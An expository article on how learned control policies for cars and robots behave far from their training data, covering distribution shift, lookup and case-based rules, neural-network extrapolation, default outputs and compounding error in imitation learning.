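# How learned policies behave when nothing in their training or memory resembles the present situation

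## What it means for a situation to have no close precedent

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent, such as a robot arm, game-playing program or driverless car, observes to what it does. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve through trial and reward, a policy is written π(a | s), the probability of each action a in each state s. An engineer can write a policy by hand, whereas a learned policy gets these probabilities from examples, such as recordings of people driving or practice runs in a simulator. The examples come from a training distribution, which describes what situations occur and how often. For a driverless car, this might be mostly dry roads in daylight, with a little snow and no horses on the motorway, but the policy still has to output an action if a horse appears.

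### A truck full of traffic lights

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) recounts what happened when a Tesla followed a truck carrying unlit traffic lights to a building site. A human driver would see cargo, but the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the vehicle, and the driver-assistance system disengaged. It is hard to blame any one component, since the objects were traffic lights and cars should obey traffic lights. Elhafsi and colleagues recreated the problem in a driving simulator, with 18 scenes of a truck transporting a traffic light and 16 of a stop sign pictured on a billboard or poster. Their edge cases all made the simulated car stop somewhere unsafe, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway. The car's planner was a short set of hand-written rules, so this kind of failure is not limited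 to learned policies.

The car could instead use a lookup policy, which stores past moments, each pairing a camera image with what a human driver did. To act, it finds the stored images most similar to the present one and reuses their actions, on the assumption that similar observations call for similar actions. When it combines the actions from the k closest cases, the method is called k-nearest neighbours (k-NN). *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation* (Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues, 2021) tests such a policy on a robot that opens cabinet doors. Its memory came from 71 demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing the task with a handheld grabbing tool that has a camera on it. The robot succeeded 80% of the time on doors from the demonstrations and 40% of the time in new scenes.

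A neural network does not keep an explicit store of this kind, but the difference may be smaller than it sounds. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu et al., 2025) argues that diffusion policies, a popular type of neural-network robot controller, in effect find the closest training image and replay the movements paired with it when trained on few demonstrations.

A precedent is a situation in the training data or memory close enough to the present one that the action taken then would still work. When the lookup car is behind the truck carrying traffic lights, its memory holds plenty of images with traffic lights in them, many from junctions where the driver stopped. If its search returns those images, the car brakes on the motorway, so the junctions are not precedents, even though the lights look alike. The memory probably also holds moments behind a truck loaded with pipes, where the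 driver just kept a safe distance. Those moments are precedents, because keeping a safe distance would work here too.

Lookup therefore depends on two regularities, which Leake and Wilson (1999) described for case-based reasoning, an older field that solves problems using stored cases. Similar problems must have similar solutions, and new problems must resemble old ones. Leake and Wilson point out that neither is guaranteed, and that a system that starts with both can lose them as its users, tasks or surroundings change.

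### Close by which measure?

Distance in raw input, such as the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images, is a poor guide to whether two situations call for the same action. Images of the same stretch of road at noon and at dusk differ in nearly every pixel, but the steering should be the same. Conversely, a small no-entry sign at the mouth of a side street changes few pixels but means the car should not drive in. In an image of 84 by 420 pixels, a size that researchers have used for simulated driving, a sign 15 pixels square covers less than 1% of the picture.

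Most systems compare internal representations instead. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and two images count as close if their lists are close. Which images end up close depends on how the network was trained. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) trained a network so that the distance between two images tracked how differently the two situations would play out, in rewards and in what came next. In simulated highway driving, the network grouped together scenes with an obstacle on the right, whether it was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck, and ignored clouds and the position of the sun. In simulated robot tasks, their network placed pairs of images with the same task-relevant content close together, while a network trained to reproduce its input images placed those pairs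 far apart.

A representation can also discard too much. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that led human labellers to put them in a different class. Image classifiers that were provably robust to changes of that size still gave the original label, which was now wrong.

What matters in the end is whether the two situations call for the same action. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a measure:

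$$d^{*}(x,y) = \mathrm{DIST}\big(\pi^{*}(x), \pi^{*}(y)\big) + \gamma\, W_1(d^{*})\big(P^{\pi^{*}}(\cdot \mid x),\, P^{\pi^{*}}(\cdot \mid y)\big)$$

Here π* is the best possible policy. The DIST term is the difference between the best actions in situations x and y. The second term applies the same measure to the situations that follow if the agent acts according to π* from each. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Two situations are close if their best actions are similar now and stay similar afterwards.

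Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound for this measure that pixel distance cannot offer. If an agent always copies the best action from the closest known situation, its total departure from the best policy, with later steps discounted by γ, is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the distance from its starting point to the nearest known situation. At distance zero, copying is optimal. The bound is informative only for distances below 1/(1 + γ), or roughly one half when the future counts almost as much as the present. However, computing d* for a new environment requires the best policy for that environment, and an agent with that policy would not need to copy. A working system has to use pixels or representations instead, and the truck is an example of how that substitute can fail.

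### New appearances, changed rules and new combinations

Engineers usually describe unfamiliar inputs as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning inputs that the training distribution would produce rarely or never. The term has no agreed boundary, as Sinha, Sharma and colleagues note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022). For example, in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues brightened the photographs in a standard test set step by step. A classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, but these figures don't establish at which step the photographs became OOD.

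A situation can be out of distribution (OOD) and still have a precedent. An input is OOD if the training distribution rarely or never produces it, but an earlier situation still serves as a precedent if the action that worked then works now. A car that learned to drive by day receives OOD images at night, yet most of its daytime precedents still hold. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same.

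The right action can also change while the input looks familiar. On 3 September 1967, Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right. An unmarked country lane looked the same that morning as it had the week before, and a policy trained on August's driving would have kept left, towards oncoming cars. This is concept shift, a change in the rule that links inputs to correct answers. A check for unusual images would not detect it. Sinha and colleagues observe that methods for judging when a model is unsure generally apply only to covariate shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is in fact stable.

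The truck with the traffic lights is a third kind of case, in which trucks and traffic lights are both familiar and only the combination is new. Elhafsi and colleagues call this a semantic anomaly. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) collects more examples from real roads. Graphics resembling stop signs on the back of a truck made a driverless car halt in flowing traffic, and a perception system mistook waving red and yellow flags for changing traffic lights. Adding each scene to the training data afterward helps with that scene, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts.

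The camera image is also only one of the things that can be new. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that can change: the starting situation, what the sensors deliver, how the machine carries out its chosen actions, how the world responds, and what counts as success. A car with worn brakes, for example, may be in a new situation even when its camera shows an ordinary road.

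### Interpolation and extrapolation

Researchers often sort new situations by whether they lie between the known ones (interpolation) or beyond them (extrapolation). *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example with two variables, friction and gravity. In training, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 is interpolation. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way, which the survey calls combinatorial interpolation. A test with friction at 0.2 is extrapolation. Difficulty tends to rise in that order, and according to the survey, there is no reason to expect a standard policy to be right about values completely outside its experience.

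In a small game, Agarwal and colleagues trained an agent to jump over an obstacle, using 18 of 286 combinations of obstacle position and floor height, and tested it on the rest. Their best method solved 87.0% of the test levels when the training levels were spread widely, so that most test levels fell between them. It solved 52.4% when the training levels were close together and most test levels fell outside their range. But with the same wide spread, agents that had only standard protections against overfitting solved 17.8%, even though most of the test levels still fell between training levels.

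A new point is usually called an interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the data, the shape that a tight wrapping around all the data points would make, and an extrapolation if it falls outside. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so by this definition a model that correctly classifies ordinary new photographs is extrapolating every time. Being outside the hull is therefore not by itself a sign of danger. The distinction is useful for a few meaningful quantities, such as speed, friction or the position of an obstacle, but of little use for pixels.

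### Three failures, and a case where nothing fails

When a situation has no close precedent, a system can fail to detect that it is unfamiliar, fail to respond to it, or fail to make the response safe. Sinha and colleagues treat these as separate engineering problems, and each failure can occur without the others.

In a failure of recognition, the system treats an unfamiliar situation as routine, as the simulated car did when it obeyed a picture of a stop sign. Adding a detector, which raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold, does not always help. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tried OpenAI's GPT-4o as a monitor for driving scenes. The model classed a stop sign on a billboard as normal and described it as a useful safety reminder. It also classed a truck carrying a traffic light as normal and did not mention the light.

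In a failure of response, the system detects that the situation is unfamiliar but then does the wrong thing. For example, a household robot might detect that an object is unlike any it has handled, but pick it up anyway and drop it, when it could have left it alone.

A fallback failure happens later still, when a system's response to an alarm goes wrong. That response might be stopping, asking a person or switching to a simpler controller. Sinha and colleagues imagine a delivery drone whose object detector has become unreliable. Landing is a sensible response, but with limited sensing the drone may land on a busy road.

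These failures can be hard to tell apart from the outside. One of the collected driving cases shows a car stopped while a traffic officer directs vehicles by hand. The car may have failed to detect the officer, detected the officer but chosen the wrong action, or requested help that did not come.

In a fourth case, the policy generalises and nothing goes wrong. Guérin and colleagues' classifier still got four in five photographs right after the first step of brightening, and the door-opening robot succeeded in 40% of its attempts in new scenes. An alarm on every one of those inputs would have thrown away good answers. For this reason, *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) proposes that a robot's detector should ignore new colours and lighting and react only to differences that affect the task, such as more densely packed obstacles.

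Four kinds of evidence support different conclusions about how policies behave in unfamiliar situations. Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions. Controlled experiments show how a particular change affects a particular policy, though Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of methods depended on which part of the task changed. Detector tests measure how well a score identifies inputs that researchers chose as unfamiliar, and Guérin and colleagues warn that excellent results can give a false impression of safety. Deployment records show what went wrong on real roads, but they often leave the cause uncertain and miss many of the odd situations that cars handled without trouble.

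## Theory: what stored-case rules and neural networks output far from their data

A policy's output far from its data depends partly on its formula, so researchers can work out some cases mathematically before building a robot. Lookup policies and neural networks behave differently there, and some well-known results about networks seem to contradict each other.

### Lookup weights depend only on relative distance

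Suppose the lookup car averages the actions from its k nearest stored moments, which are at distances d₁ to d_k. A common choice of weights is the softmax:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-d_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(-d_j/t)}$$

The temperature t sets how strongly the rule favours closer cases. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) gives this formula for a robot arm. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Each stored action is an action chunk, a short sequence of movements.

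Take two neighbours at distances 0.1 and 0.3, with t = 0.1. The exponentials are exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(−3) = 0.050, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If both neighbours were 10 units further away, at 10.1 and 10.3, the weights would still be 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a constant c to every distance multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{-(d_i+c)/t}}{\sum_j e^{-(d_j+c)/t}} = \frac{e^{-c/t}\,e^{-d_i/t}}{e^{-c/t}\sum_j e^{-d_j/t}} = w_i$$

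The policy therefore favours the nearer case just as strongly when neither case resembles the present situation. This mismatch can't be detected from the action alone, but it can be detected from the raw distances, which some detectors use to flag unfamiliar situations.

A weighted average of retrieved actions is never more extreme than the most extreme action in it. If the retrieved drivers all steered between 5° left and 5° right, the car will too, even when it needs to swerve 20°. Grachev and colleagues likewise caution that retrieval cannot extrapolate beyond its memory.

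The code that Grachev and colleagues ran uses a slightly different formula, in which the temperature is a constant T times the average distance of the retrieved neighbours. With T = 0.5, the near pair still gets weights of 0.88 and 0.12, but the pair at 10.1 and 10.3 gets 0.51 and 0.49, which is almost a plain average. However, multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the weights, so neighbours at 10 and 30 also get 0.88 and 0.12.

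### Scores that shrink as similarity falls

Economists have studied a stored-case rule without this normalisation. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, model a person who judges each available act by how well it went in similar situations:

$$U(a) = \sum_{(q,a,r)\in M} s(p,q)\,u(r)$$

Here p is the present problem and M is the memory. Each case in M records a past problem q, the act a that someone chose and the result r. The similarity s lies between 0 and 1, and the utility u measures how good the result was.

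The car's memory might hold two cases of keeping a safe distance, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the present situation and a utility of 5 each. The score for that act is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. Changing lanes appears once, with a similarity of 0.9 and a utility of 6, and scores 5.4, so the car keeps its distance. In a much stranger situation, where every similarity is a hundredth of what it was, the scores are 0.07 and 0.054. These low scores show that the stored cases have little relevance, but the car makes the same choice. If the similarities fell unevenly, the ranking could change, though not necessarily in favour of the safer act.

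The low scores affect the choice once there is an outside option whose value doesn't depend on similarity. Suppose that handing over to a person is always worth 1. The rule then acts on its own in the familiar situation, where its best action scores 7, but hands over in the strange one, where that action scores 0.07. It switches when the similarities fall below a seventh of their original values.

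Case-based decision theory gives every act missing from memory a value of zero, so a fall in similarity alone cannot make the rule switch from a remembered act to an untried one. A positive score shrinks towards zero without falling below it, so a remembered act that went well beats an untried one at any similarity above zero. If every remembered act has a negative score, the untried act wins, again at any similarity above zero. In *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) call the zero point the aspiration level. They concede that giving every new act the same zero is implausible, since someone who once owned a house in a neighbourhood has learned something about the other houses there. They therefore propose measuring similarity between problem-act pairs.

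Changing the aspiration level alone can change which act is chosen. *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* gives an example in which one act paid 1 on each of ten occasions and another paid 4 on each of two, all equally similar to the present. With the aspiration level at 0, the totals are 10 and 8, so the first act wins. With the level at 2, which is subtracted from each payoff, the totals are −10 and 4, so the second act wins.

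The book also covers a version of the rule that divides by total similarity, so each act's score is a weighted average of its past utilities. With a single case in memory, the act then scores the full u(r) at any similarity above zero, and 0 if the similarity is zero. The softmax lookup has much the same defect, and the book describes the averaged rule as less convincing when memory holds only remote cases. A later model, in *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty* (Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson, 2020), adds general theories to the stored cases, so a decision need not rest on similarity alone.

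### Networks that continue in a straight line

A neural network's behaviour far from its data depends on its architecture and training. The best-studied networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. As an input moves straight out from the origin, units switch on and off. Eventually the switching stops, and from there the network's output follows a straight line.

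Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove how quickly this happens for a network with two layers. Let v be a direction and x₀ = tv a point at distance t along it (t is no longer a temperature). As t grows,

$$\frac{f(x_0+hv)-f(x_0)}{h} \to \beta_v \quad \text{for any } h>0,$$

where the slope β_v depends on the direction and the training data. The gap between the actual slope and β_v shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by t. The proof assumes training on squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and learns in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the outputs beyond the data almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99.

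Extrapolating in a straight line could be dangerous for a driver. Suppose braking distance in metres is v²/100, where v is the speed in km/h, and a network has learned this from speeds up to 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, the distance is 36 metres and is rising at 1.2 metres per km/h. A network that continues at this rate predicts 108 metres at 120 km/h, but the car needs 144 metres to stop.

Xu and colleagues prove that when the true relationship is linear, their network learns the correct function everywhere, given enough data that covers every direction from the origin. The errors were much larger if one input never varied in training or was always positive. They compare such training data to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing.

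The same straight lines push a classifier's confidence toward 100%. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Its confidence is the largest probability. Suppose there are two classes, one leads by 0.5 points, and the lead grows in proportion as the input is scaled up. The confidence is 62% at first, 99.3% at ten times the size and 99.995% at twenty times. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that for almost every input, confidence in some class approaches 100% as the input is scaled up. The proof requires only that no two classes have scores that change identically with the input, which is almost certainly true of ordinary trained networks.

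Pixels have a maximum brightness, so nobody can scale a valid image up forever. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested noise images within the normal range, then adjusted each one slightly to raise the network's confidence.

| Training images | Average confidence on normal test images | On noise | On adjusted noise | Typical scaling of random noise that gave 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
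| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100% | 1.5 times |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100% | 28.1 times |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% | 8.1 times |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100% | 9.9 times |

Plain noise lowered the confidence of all four networks, but it stayed far above 10%, the level of a random guess among ten classes.

Hein and colleagues contrast these networks with radial basis function networks, which score each class by a weighted sum of similarities to the training points. Like Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula, this sum is not normalised, so every score approaches zero far from the data. The softmax then gives every class nearly the same probability.

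### Networks that fall back on a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report that networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, tend to do something else. As inputs become less familiar, the predictions drift towards one constant, which is often close to the optimal constant solution (OCS). This is the best single answer that a model could give if it had to ignore its input:

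$$f^{*}_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

The yᵢ are the N correct answers in the training data, and the loss 𝓛 is the penalty that training minimises. For an ordinary classifier, the OCS is the frequency of each class in the training data. For a network trained with squared error, it is the average of the training answers. For a network that predicts an average and a spread, it is that same average with a wide spread.

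They trained on eight datasets and tested each network on a shifted version of its task:

- small photographs with added corruptions such as noise
- everyday photographs, then artistic renditions and sketches of the same things
- product photos of household objects, then clip art and paintings
- skin images, then ones from patients in other countries
- faces, then blurred faces
- two sets of animals and objects, each followed by new subtypes of the same classes
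- Amazon reviews, then reviews by other customers.

The OOD score measures how unfamiliar the new inputs are. It is the average probability, over the new inputs, that a simple classifier trained to tell them from the training inputs gives to the correct label. The score is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. Across image and text networks and three loss functions, predictions were generally closer to the OCS when the OOD score was higher. Networks that predicted a spread also predicted a wider one at higher scores, so the outputs were not all simply shrinking towards zero.

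Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the OOD score can be high even for images the network has learned well. A test set that contains only one kind of training image gets a high score because it is easy to tell apart from the full training set. The Amazon test is less independent than the others. To strengthen the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only reviews that the model had misclassified, and a classifier is often less confident when it is wrong.

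Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming features by weights and adds a fixed number, the bias. Kang and colleagues argue that training aligns the weights with the few directions in which familiar features vary. Unfamiliar features align with the weights less well, so less of the signal survives each multiplication, and by the last layers the biases largely determine the output. The team measured this shrinkage in networks for digits and photographs. When they computed the last layers' output with no incoming signal, it was close to the OCS.

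They also prove part of this for an idealised deep ReLU network. If features at some layer fall outside one narrow direction, the final output must be small. The theorem does not establish that unfamiliar inputs produce such features, so that claim rests on the measurements. They also show that the final bias depends only on the training examples that are hardest for the network to separate. The bias matches the OCS if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole dataset.

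Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Adversarial images of digits, which they altered to mislead the classifier, produced larger features than normal and pushed the predictions away from the OCS. A network that estimates age from faces drifted towards the OCS when the faces were blurred, but speckled noise made it predict higher ages instead, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Kang and colleagues do not yet have a rule for when the drift will occur.

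### Why both results can be true

The results cover different ways of moving away from the data. Xu, Hein and their colleagues move an input outwards in one direction without limit. Kang and colleagues change an input's content while keeping its size bounded, and their theorem assumes inputs of length at most 1.

Both effects appear in a single unit that takes the dot product of a pair of features with (3, 0) and adds a bias of 0.1. A familiar pair, (2, 0.1), gives 6.1. An unfamiliar pair of the same length, (0.1, 2), gives 0.4, which is close to the bias. Scaling the unfamiliar pair up a hundredfold, to (10, 200), gives 30.1. The output falls toward the bias as the features turn away from the learned direction, but it grows without limit as they are scaled up.

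However, the drift does not always occur when inputs are bounded. The adjusted noise images in the table had normal pixel values, but the network still gave 100% confidence. The plain noise results fit Kang and colleagues' account better, though the drift was only partial. The network's confidence was 82.5%, while a full return to the OCS would have lowered it to about 10% for the ten photograph classes.

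Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard size, can limit a network's output far from its data. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study infinitely wide networks and average their output over random starting weights. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make this average grow without limit as inputs move away from the data. A single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the average within a finite bound at any distance. The bound may be loose. It also depends on how the network was trained, because they prove that other weights can fit the data equally well and still give unlimited outputs. In their small experiments, standard networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised ones levelled off. Levelling off keeps the output stable but gives wrong predictions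 if the true relationship is a rising line.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a constant default for another kind of network, which makes predictions about a table of data by comparing a new row with the rows it has been given. The proof assumes that a very unfamiliar row matches all the known rows about equally well. The network then averages over all of them and gives every such row the same prediction. The proof describes the limit as rows become more unfamiliar, so predictions for real unfamiliar rows may move only part of the way toward this default.

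*Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts both the straight-line and the constant results as correct under their own conditions, but argues that the constant is more dangerous in that its errors are harder to notice. Anyone would see that a steering command of 400° from a straight-line extrapolation is wrong, but a constant command of 2° would look normal.

### What a default output means for steering

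Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle, and the driver steered 20° left (−20) in half of the training examples and 20° right (+20) in the other half. For a network trained on squared error, the optimal constant solution (OCS) is 0°, which is straight into the obstacle. Always answering 0° gives an average squared error of 400, the lowest of any constant. Always steering 20° right gives 800, because it is exactly right in half of the examples and 40° off in the rest.

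Lookup policies can make the same mistake. If the nearer of two neighbours steered 20° right and the other steered 20° left, weights of 0.88 and 0.12 give about 15° right, while nearly equal weights of 0.51 and 0.49 give only 0.4° right. To limit this, some of Grachev and colleagues' policies reduce the weight of neighbours whose actions differ from those of the main group.

A network that chooses between separate actions avoids the impossible average but defaults to the most common action, which for a car is probably continuing in its lane. Diffusion policies might replay one training sequence instead of averaging several. Kang and colleagues did not test robots or driving, and they leave imitation learning, in which a policy learns from demonstrations, to future research. The steering example is therefore an inference from their result.

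### Choosing the default

If a network tends to output a constant far from its training data, engineers can try to make that constant a safe one. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer to a photograph. The reward was 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. Abstaining is therefore the best default, and the networks abstained more often as the images became less like those they were trained on.

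Kang and colleagues compared the reward-predicting network with a standard classifier on four datasets. Both earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting network's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. The standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct answer in its training data. The researchers say that other methods would probably beat theirs, and that they aimed to show how the training objective changes behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

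The same rewards would not make a car cautious. Suppose that carrying on is correct in 95% of the training moments. Carrying on then earns an average reward of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.75, which is better than the 0 for handing over to a person, so the default is to carry on. To make handing over the default, the penalty for a mistake would have to be more than 19. Everyday driving data contain many moments when carrying on is right, so the penalty has to be large enough to offset them.

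Another approach is to train the default directly. Hein and colleagues made half of each training batch noise and taught the network to give every class equal probability on it. They also altered each noise image slightly, to make it as misleading as they could, and trained on the result. For the network with ten photograph classes, confidence on this altered noise fell from 100% to 11.2%, with no loss of accuracy on normal photographs. Confidence on images of house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%. But on photographs from the 100-class dataset, which look much like the training images, it stayed at 76.4%. The network had learned to be unsure about things that look like noise, so this training may not help with most new situations on a road, which do not look like noise.

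In *XQCfD*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) design a robot policy that defaults to random actions far from its training demonstrations. The robot first learns to copy the demonstrations, then improves through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from the copied policy. An ordinary network may have settled on arbitrary actions in states far from the demonstrations, and the penalty would discourage the robot from trying others. Palenicek and colleagues instead pass the network's features through fixed random periodic functions, so that the similarity between two states depends on the distance between their features. The resulting policy copies the demonstrations in nearby states and returns to a wide, nearly uniform spread of actions farther away.

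Random movement helps a robot learning in a simulator discover better actions, but it would be a dangerous default for a car on a motorway. The design also measures distance in the network's features, so it would not help if the network gave the truck full of traffic lights almost the same features as a junction.

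## Theory: how a policy's own errors carry it away from its data

A policy can end up in unfamiliar situations even when nothing in the world has changed since training. Suppose a car learns from recordings of a driver who always stays within 20 cm of the centre of the lane. The car steers slightly too far right and ends up 40 cm off centre. The driver never went there, so the recordings contain no example of how to get back. The car's next action is therefore less reliable and may take it further out, where its training helps even less. Researchers call this compounding error.

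### From one mistake to many

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the demonstrator's observation. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that its performance guarantee worsens with the square of the task's length.

Let T be the number of steps in the task. Let ε be the average chance per step that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, measured in states that the demonstrator visited. Each step costs between 0 and 1. The chance of at least one mistake in a run is then at most Tε. After a mistake, the policy may be somewhere the demonstrator never went, where ε gives no information about its behaviour. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which costs at most T. Multiplying the two gives the bound:

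$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + T^{2}\varepsilon$$

Here J is the expected total cost of a run, and π* now stands for the demonstrator's policy. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound allows 10 extra mistakes. The average is lower if mistakes are equally likely at every step, because a mistake can only ruin the steps that are left:

| Steps in the task | Runs with at least one mistake | Average mistakes if the policy recovers at once | Average mistakes if it never recovers |
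|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1 | 368 |

Individual runs differ widely from these averages. About 90% of the 100-step runs contain no mistakes, so a short test could easily miss the problem. The other runs average 51 wrong steps if the policy never recovers.

### Asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do have costs that grow with T², where T is the number of steps. They also prove a better bound for policies that make few mistakes in the states they reach themselves. If ε is the error rate in those states, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. For a slight drift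 within the lane, u is small, but for driving off a bridge it is close to the number of steps left, and the bound grows with T² again.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the data that this bound calls for:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
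4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat from step 2.
5. Keep whichever policy does best in validation.

In DAgger, if the learned policy lets a car drift 40 cm off centre, an expert labels that situation with the correct action, such as steering left, and the next policy learns from it. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. It outperformed earlier methods on both. Controllers that steer a robot back to familiar states rely on the same idea, as does training on corrected failures.

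DAgger needs an expert who can label every state the learner visits. Its guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT if each round includes unlimited runs, and to the square of uT if each round includes only a few. Training also requires letting the early policies make mistakes, which does little harm in a game but is dangerous on a road. The expert can take control for part of each early round, but the policy still has to reach the bad states its own errors lead to for the data to be useful.

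### When long tasks carry no extra penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that ordinary behaviour cloning can do much better than T² suggests. They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by log(1/p) when it gives the demonstrator's action a probability of p. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, the lost reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

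$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 8.5% of R, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof uses the fact that the learner's and demonstrator's runs are identical until the two first disagree. The chance that a run contains a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so demonstrations are enough to estimate it. A run with a disagreement loses at most R.

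This is consistent with the T² bound, which takes the error rate per step as given, while Foster and colleagues show how that rate depends on the data. A demonstration twice as long contains twice as many examples of the same rule, so the error rate per step can halve while the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run stays the same.

The result assumes that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own, which may not hold if a driver used a mirror that the car's camera cannot see. It also assumes that the policy applies the same rule, with shared parameters, at every step. If each step has its own rule, longer demonstrations no longer provide more examples of each one, and DAgger can regain its advantage. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, the maximum total reward R equals the number of steps T, and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task. If the demonstrator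 acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations required can grow with T².

Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, with rewards scaled so that the length of a run did not affect the total. Longer runs did not increase the loss in either, and in BeamRider they reduced it slightly.

### When small errors grow exponentially

Counting disagreements works when a policy chooses between separate actions, such as left and right. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a learned policy will almost never match the demonstrator exactly. If 2.01° counts as a mistake when the driver steered 2.00°, then ε is 1 and the T² bound is true but useless. Error therefore has to be measured by its size, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this can grow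 exponentially with T.

Suppose a robot arm drifts off its path, and its motors would shrink the deviation by 10% per step if left alone. The learned policy responds by pushing the wrong way, which adds 15% per step. The deviation therefore grows by 5% per step, and 1 mm becomes 13 cm after 100 steps. The policy's training error can still be close to zero, because the demonstrator never left the path and the recordings contain no examples of how to respond to a deviation.

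Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which simple policies cannot avoid this kind of growth. The demonstrators act smoothly and predictably, and the systems are stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance fade exponentially. Yet for any method that learns a smooth policy with at most a fixed amount of added randomness, there is a problem in the family where the policy's error in use grows at least in proportion to 1.05^T times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling.

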